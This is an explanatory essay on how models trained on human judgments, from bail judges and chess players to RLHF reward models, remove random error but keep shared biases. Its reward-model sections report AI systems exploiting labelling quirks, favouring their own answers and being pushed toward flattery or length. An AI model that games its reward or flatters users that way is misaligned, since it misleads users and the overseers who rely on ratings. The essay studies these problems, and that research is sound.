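When a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest rose by 10 points, the chance that a judge jailed them rose by about 6 points. When the face score rose by 10 points, the chance of jail rose by about 7 points. If judges cared about the face only as a sign of risk, a 10-point rise in the face score should have come with a rise in risk large enough to explain those 7 points, which is about 11.4 points. Among released defendants, risk actually rose by about 6 points.

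The missing outcomes are unlikely to close this gap, because the link between face and rearrest would have to be nearly five times as strong among jailed defendants as among released ones. Police may also be quicker to arrest people with certain faces, in which case the records overstate the link between face and behaviour.

Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the judges were making a mistake. They calculate that the judges reacted almost twice as strongly to risk associated with the face as to predicted risk in general. The judges may have given the face too much weight, or they may have given other signs of risk too little, as judges in New York did with criminal records.

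Judges might also have been trying to protect some defendants. Someone who looks unkempt may be homeless or ill, and a judge may think they would be safer in custody. The results held when the researchers adjusted for drug charges and for how poor or mentally unwell each defendant looked to other people in a photograph, but such impressions are a weak substitute for knowing the defendant's circumstances.

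An experiment provides some evidence that appearance itself affects decisions. Participants saw altered faces randomly paired with criminal records and decided, as if they were judges, whether to jail each defendant. They were more likely to jail defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. Grooming had as large an effect as a change of 4 percentile points in the defendant's risk ranking, and heaviness had as large an effect as a change of 6. But the participants were not judges, and people may choose differently when their decisions have consequences. A stronger test would change how defendants look before an actual hearing, for example by giving some of them help with grooming.

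### Choices that no accurate beliefs can explain

Researchers can sometimes show that a judge is making mistakes without knowing what the judge saw or how much the judge dislikes jailing people. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) derives a statistical test that checks for decisions that would make sense only if the judge were wrong about risk. The test can also apply to hiring and medical diagnosis.

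Suppose courts assign defendants to judges at random. A strict judge and a lenient one each see 100 defendants from out of town, all similar in age and charge. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 9 miss court. The lenient judge releases 95, of whom 15 miss court. Even if all five people the lenient judge jailed would have missed court, the total would be 20 in 100. At that rate, 20 of the strict judge's defendants would miss court if all were released. Nine of those were released, so at most 11 of the 40 people the strict judge jailed (27.5%) would have missed court.

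The strict judge also sees 100 local defendants of the same age and charge and releases 50, of whom 20 (40%) miss court. A judge with accurate beliefs who wanted only to balance missed court dates against jailing would release people below some level of risk and jail those above it. No single level can explain this judge's decisions, because it would have to be at least 40% to explain why the judge released those local defendants, but no more than 27.5% to explain why the judge jailed out-of-town ones.

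Private information can't resolve the contradiction, because 40% of the local defendants who were released still missed court, whatever the judge noticed about them. But the judge might object more to jailing local people, perhaps because they have families nearby, and so accept a higher risk from them than from other defendants. The test therefore requires the researcher to assume that some recorded facts affect a judge's decisions only through risk. It can allow for leniency based on other facts, such as age.

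By this test, at least 20% of the New York judges studied made prediction mistakes, a figure Courthouse News also quotes from the published paper. The figure is a minimum because a judge can make mistakes without contradicting themselves this clearly. If the lenient judge in the example had released only 80 people, the strict judge's decisions might have passed the test.

Failing the test also doesn't prove that a judge's mistakes are consistent. A judge who decided by tossing a coin would fail too, because they would jail many low-risk people and release many high-risk ones. Rambachan provides methods for estimating which way a judge's predictions are wrong, and these are more useful than the test for finding the cause.

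Random assignment can also help test a cause that researchers already suspect. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used it to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants in New York, including those whom judges had jailed. Judges released white defendants more often. Differences in risk explained about a third of the gap, and the rest came from judges treating equally risky people differently. The judges may have been reacting to race itself or to something associated with it, and these causes would call for different remedies.

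### Predictable blunders in chess

Chess avoids most of these difficulties. Both players see the whole board, they usually want to win, and a computer can identify the best moves. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses positions with so few pieces left that computers have solved them completely. It tests how well a player's skill, the time available and the difficulty of the position predict mistakes. Difficulty was by far the best predictor, so mistakes depend heavily on the position and are not just random lapses.

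When a player makes a serious blunder, the Maia networks predict the exact move more than 25% of the time, according to their developers. A typical position has around 30 legal moves, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. Many players evidently fall for the same tempting but bad moves.

Maia's networks predict just over half of all moves but only 25% of blunders, as one would expect if blunders contain more noise. The 25% is a minimum for the share of blunders that follow a pattern, because a better model might find patterns in the rest.

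A model can predict a blunder without showing what caused it. The player may have overlooked a threat, or seen it and miscalculated. Looking inside the network may not show which happened, since Jiao and colleagues found that Maia-2 still represents a threat when it imitates a beginner who misses it. Researchers could instead alter the position slightly, as Ludwig and Mullainathan altered faces, and see which changes make the blunder less likely.

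### How much of the error is noise?

A model can beat the expert it copies by removing noise, even if noise isn't most of the expert's error. In Goldberg's study, replacing psychologists with models of themselves improved accuracy far less than using a formula fitted to the patients' actual diagnoses. Giving the test scores the right weights therefore mattered much more than applying the psychologists' own weights consistently.

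The bail study supports the same conclusion, since the model of the judges achieved only a third to a half of the outcome-trained model's improvement. Neither comparison measures the effect of inconsistency exactly, because a model of an expert also loses any useful information that only the expert has. But both suggest that consistent errors can matter at least as much as inconsistency, even where the model does better than the expert.

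How much of a decision looks like noise also depends on the model's data. A model trained only on court records leaves out a judge's reaction to an untidy defendant, but one also trained on mug shots can learn and repeat it. Adding photographs could therefore make a model better at predicting judges' decisions but worse at deciding whom to jail.

More information helps a model trained on outcomes if there are enough cases to learn from. When a model is trained to predict an expert's decisions, more information also helps it copy the expert's mistakes, so the usual advice to give a model as much information as possible may not apply.

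### Explanations made up afterwards

People can easily invent an explanation for someone's decisions after seeing them. If researchers record 20 unrelated yes-or-no facts about each defendant, each as likely to be true as false, two defendants will differ on about ten of them. Any of these differences could seem to explain why a judge jailed one defendant and released the other, but most of the explanations would be wrong.

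Large datasets rule out many of these explanations, but researchers can still keep trying models until one gives an interesting result. Ludwig and Mullainathan guarded against this by setting aside 19,009 arrests, which they didn't analyse until a journal had accepted their paper. Their main results also held for these arrests, so the patterns were probably not accidental. This doesn't show what caused them.

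Their method also depends on people to put the differences into words, so it can't discover a feature that people have no concept for. They suggested that language models such as GPT-4 might eventually do this instead. That would be cheaper and faster than recruiting participants, but a language model would have learned its concepts from human writing and might miss similar features.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) uses a language model in this way to study text. Its method breaks a collection of texts down into many simple features and finds the ones that predict some behaviour, such as whether readers click on a headline. A language model then reads examples and describes each feature in plain words, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as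 earlier methods and used far less computing power.

The language model is limited to describing patterns that the data already support, so it has less room to invent a cause than if someone had asked it why people click. Its description can still be wrong, so researchers have to find the feature in new texts and test whether it predicts the behaviour there.

A feature can predict experts' decisions without leading them into error, so researchers would have to apply such a method to both decisions and outcomes to find mistakes. In emergency medicine, for example, they could search the notes that nurses write when patients arrive for phrases that predict that doctors will order a heart test but don't predict a blocked artery. They could then remove such a phrase from some of the notes at random and see whether doctors order fewer unnecessary tests.

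## What follows for AI systems trained on human data

Most chatbots first learn to predict text that people wrote, and then learn from people's ratings of their answers. Either stage could remove people's random errors while keeping the errors they share, as models of judges and doctors do.

Some evidence suggests that the first stage resembles the chess experiments. Zhang and colleagues asked language models with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters questions about passages from Wikipedia, and the models did better at low temperatures. But the experiment didn't compare the models with the people whose writing they learned from, so it doesn't show that the models outperformed those people.

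The second stage often includes an explicit model of the expert, called a reward model. It predicts which of two answers a rater would prefer.

### How a reward model learns

A well-known early example is the reward model for OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how a team of about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same request. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs to learn from, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The reward model, itself an adapted language model, learned to give each answer a score r. The scores of two answers, A and B, give the probability that a rater prefers A:

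P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, A's score ends up about one point above B's. The chatbot then writes new answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores, without a person having to read each answer.

A reward model, like Goldberg's formulas, averages out individual lapses but is not trained on whether the advice people chose turned out to be good. Pretraining might improve it further, as in weak-to-strong generalization, but Burns and colleagues found only a small effect when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

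### Agreement with raters

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in their training data and 69.6% of choices by other raters. They therefore predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would have.

Several recent studies allow a similar comparison, although not all use reward models. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals and an automated grader based on GPT-5 each compared AI systems' work with a human expert's. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write a marking scheme for each research question, so that a second model using the scheme would choose the same reports as experts. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare chatbot answers written with and without personal information about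 them. *MKA* (2026) had people and an automated grader check professional work against factual criteria, such as whether a calculated value was correct.

| What people judged | Agreement between people | Agreement between the model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to requests (InstructGPT) | 72.6% | 72.4% for familiar raters, 69.6% for others |
| Professional work | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| Research reports | 71.4% | 65.7% |
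| Personalised answers, clear preferences only | 73.9% (the same person, three days later) | 72.8% |
| Factual checks | 99.8% | 96.2% |

In none of these studies did the model agree with people more than people agreed with one another or with themselves.

A model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other, as some diagnostic models did. The experts' 71.4% agreement in the marking-scheme paper therefore need not limit a model trained on their preferences, although the paper calls it "a practical upper bound". Suppose 84% of raters prefer the same answer in every comparison. Two raters both choose the popular answer or both choose the other one about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). A model that always chooses the popular answer agrees with a rater 84% of the time.

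Suppose instead that raters are unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. They again agree 73% of the time, but no model can score above 73%. So if the raters are interchangeable, 73% agreement means the best possible model would score between 73% and 84%.

For the research reports, the range for the best possible score is even wider, because the model had to predict the majority vote of three experts. The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, which by a similar calculation puts it between about 72% and 92%. The paper attributes most of the model's remaining errors to ambiguous cases, but many of them may be due to flaws in the model.

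Differences between reward models also show that rater noise isn't the only problem. *DualEval* (2026) tested its own reward model and a publicly available one on the same human choices. Its own model predicted the preferred answer more often, both on 376 general requests (74.2% versus 59.6%) and on 120 mathematics requests (87.5% versus 70.8%). Because both models were tested against the same noisy choices, that noise can't explain the public model's lower scores.

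An automated grader can sometimes track people's average opinion even when individuals disagree a lot. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, three people with a background in the subject graded the same 20 statements, and their grades had a reliability of only 0.37, where 1 is perfect. Yet a language model's grades had a rank correlation of 0.72 with people's average grades on 59 statements. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show how much the model beat a single grader.

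On the factual checks, by contrast, people hardly ever disagreed, so there was almost no noise to remove, and the automated grader mostly added errors.

As with diagnostic panels, agreement with raters can't show that a reward model judges better than they do. A better test would be to train a reward model on raters' fallible choices between pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair is known to be correct, and see whether the model picks the correct answer more often than the raters do. The agreement figures above don't come from such a test.

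### How training amplifies a small preference

Suppose raters slightly favor long answers, choosing the longer of two equally good ones 55% of the time. The reward model learns this preference and scores the longer answer 0.2 points higher. Training the chatbot to earn high scores then pushes it toward choosing the longer answer every time.

Developers usually limit this by adding a penalty for moving away from the original language model's behaviour, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Call the weight of the penalty β. If the original model wrote long and short answers equally often, the chatbot that best balances reward against penalty writes the longer one with probability

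0.55^(1/β) / (0.55^(1/β) + 0.45^(1/β))

This is the temperature formula with β in place of T, so a weak penalty has the same effect as a low temperature. If β is 1, the chatbot writes the longer answer 55% of the time, just as often as raters prefer it. If β is 0.1, it writes the longer answer 88% of the time, and if β is 0.02, almost 100% of the time.

The same process can make a chatbot better than its raters. If raters choose a correct answer over a subtly wrong one only 55% of the time, a chatbot trained on their choices with β at 0.1 would give the correct one 88% of the time. The training doesn't distinguish a preference for accuracy from a preference for length or flattery, so it strengthens all of them. Glickman and Sharot measured this kind of amplification without reinforcement learning. People in their study had a slight tendency to call faces sad, and a model trained on their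 answers had a strong one.

Reinforcement learning can go further because the chatbot isn't limited to answers like the ones people rated. It can write something longer or more flattering than any rater saw, and the reward model may still give it a high score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of this kind of training, warned that the training can reward models for exploiting quirks of the labelling process. It added that using the same raters to evaluate the result is risky, since they may like the quirks the model has learned to exploit. Scoring a diagnostic model against the panel whose labels trained it has the same problem.

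Personalised answers are a recent example of a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used information about the person, such as their job or interests, and the other did not. When the chatbot had ordinary instructions to use this information where relevant, people preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the other one 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged it to personalise as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

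Existing reward models chose the personalised answer much more often than people did, and predicted people's clear preferences only 58.8% of the time on average. A chatbot trained with one of them would probably bring up users' personal details more than users like. The study doesn't show whether the reward models picked up this error from earlier raters or developed it some other way, but a chatbot trained on their scores would learn it in either case.

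Automated graders can also make errors that people don't. The GPT-5 grader in *GDPval* agreed with experts less when it judged work by capable OpenAI models. The paper links this to evidence that language models often favour their own answers.

Using several reward models at once might not help much if they make the same mistakes. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared reward models' rankings with those from a website where people choose between pairs of things, such as a bike lane and sliced bread. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's but 0.55 with one another's. Part of this difference may come from the pictures that people on the website also saw, rather than from mistakes the models share.

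### When raters want different things

Raters often disagree because they want different things, whereas the disagreements discussed so far arose because some raters were wrong. If 60% of raters want blunt criticism of their writing and 40% want gentle criticism, a reward model trained on all of their choices gives blunt answers a higher score, and a chatbot trained to maximise that score is blunt with everyone. Outvoting the 40% might correct a mistake if the raters were doctors reading an eye photograph, but here there is no mistake to correct, and two in five users get a worse chatbot than they could have had.

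The pooled ratings look the same in both cases, a version of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Asking the same people again at least shows how much of the disagreement is inconsistency. In the personalisation study, ten participants repeated comparisons after three days. They chose the same answer again in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had called it much better, but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better, which is not clearly better than chance. Much of what looks like a difference in taste may therefore be noise, although these samples are small.

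The experts who compared research reports agreed most about law and regulation and least about the arts and daily life, where taste presumably plays a larger part.

Developers can also remove minority views before training. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset with more than 6,400 annotators, three to five people compared each pair of answers. The researchers averaged the three scores that agreed most to get the label, and left out pairs on which those three differed widely. Suppose five people give scores of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, where a positive score favours the first answer. The average of all five is 0, but the three closest scores give a label of 2 after rounding. Dropping the other two scores improves the data if those people were careless, but if they wanted something different, the reward model is not trained on their preferences.

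Reward models also seem to do worse where people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that their scores matched average human ratings less well in those cases, and suggested that this is because developers mostly train them on examples where people agree.

One alternative is to predict each rater's choices separately, as Guan and colleagues did with eye doctors. A chatbot could then use the prediction for the person it is talking to rather than the average, but this would require many ratings from each user. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead gives the reward model information about the user, so the same answer can get different scores for different people.

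A language model first reads examples of people's choices and proposes criteria that might explain them. In one run it proposed 12 criteria, three of which concerned personal information, such as whether an answer makes unwarranted assumptions about the user. An automated evaluator then compares two answers on each criterion, and a regression fitted to people's choices determines how much each criterion counts. Goldberg's formulas worked similarly, except that his factors were test scores. In a test of only 291 comparisons, the method predicted 72.8% of clear preferences among people it had not learned from, compared with 59.6% for a language model asked to choose directly.

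The method uses the same weights for every user, so it doesn't fully model people as individuals. It can learn that people dislike unwarranted assumptions and use a person's history to recognise when an assumption is unwarranted. But if one person enjoys personal touches and another with a similar history finds them intrusive, it will treat the two alike. Representing that difference would require at least some weights to vary from person to person.

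### Does human data set a ceiling?

Researchers disagree about whether an AI system that learns from human data can go far beyond human ability. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that it probably can't in many important fields. They object to rewards based on an expert's judgement of a plan before anyone has tried it. They say an agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert underrates, and they call this limit an "impenetrable ceiling".

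Silver and Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes that agents learn from the results of their actions, such as a student's exam marks or the measured strength of a new material. People can still supply these results. Someone who eats a cake and says whether it was good is reporting an outcome, whereas an expert who judges it from the recipe is only predicting one. Learning from outcomes is also why the outcome-trained bail model did better than the model of the judges.

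The main recent example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, which earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the paper, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more while a formal proving system checked its work, so most of its practice came from its own attempts.

The argument that human judgment limits a system is strong for mistakes that all raters share. However, human judgments can still produce a system better than the people who made them, since removing the noise in those judgments can be enough. Rewards based on results can also mislead, and few fields have a check as reliable as a proof checker. Silver and Sutton include "likes" among their possible rewards, for example, and a user may like a flattering answer as much as a rater does. They suggest that users'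 feedback could correct the choice of rewards, but a system that learns from this feedback again depends on human judgment.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting human text can require more ability than writing it. Someone can easily multiply two large primes and publish the product followed by the primes, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it, which may be practically impossible. A scientist can report an experiment's result from the instruments, but a model predicting the report has to work out what the experiment would show. A writer may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict one word at a time.

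Some human text, such as lab reports and news stories, records what happened as well as what people thought about it. A language model trained on this text learns partly from outcomes, and to that extent it resembles a model trained on outcomes more than a model of an expert's judgment.

Yudkowsky also claims in his essay that the prediction task is "harder than being an actual human". Critics replied that human tasks have no upper limit either, since people can always get better at predicting or achieving things. This objection doesn't refute the narrower claim that training to predict text keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level, though that doesn't mean a real model will exceed that level. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that people are also, at some level, predictors of what they will sense next. Knowing that a system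 learned by prediction therefore doesn't tell us what it can do.

Chess gives both sides some support. Models trained to imitate strong players usually play worse than those players, so a training task that could reward great skill doesn't always produce it. But Maia-2 still represents threats when it imitates a beginner who misses them, so a model can represent more than its moves show. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who can predict and perform a person's errors without being equally error-prone. To get the model's best answer, a developer has to ask for something other than faithful imitation, for example by rewarding correct results. On this view, prediction builds some of the ability and learning from results gets the model to use it, which is compatible with much of what Silver and Sutton recommend.

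Removing noise from human decisions doesn't produce discoveries. Zhang and colleagues write that their results offer no evidence that a model can produce "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising". Taking the most likely answer can find a good move that weak players often choose, but not one that none of them would consider. Combining different people's knowledge achieves more, but even in the experiments by Abreu and colleagues, an expert had supplied each fact.

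An AI system that solves an open problem in mathematics may have learned from human proofs, from people's ratings and from checking millions of its own attempts. Only an account of its training can show how much each contributed, so the solution alone doesn't establish whether human data limits what such systems can achieve.
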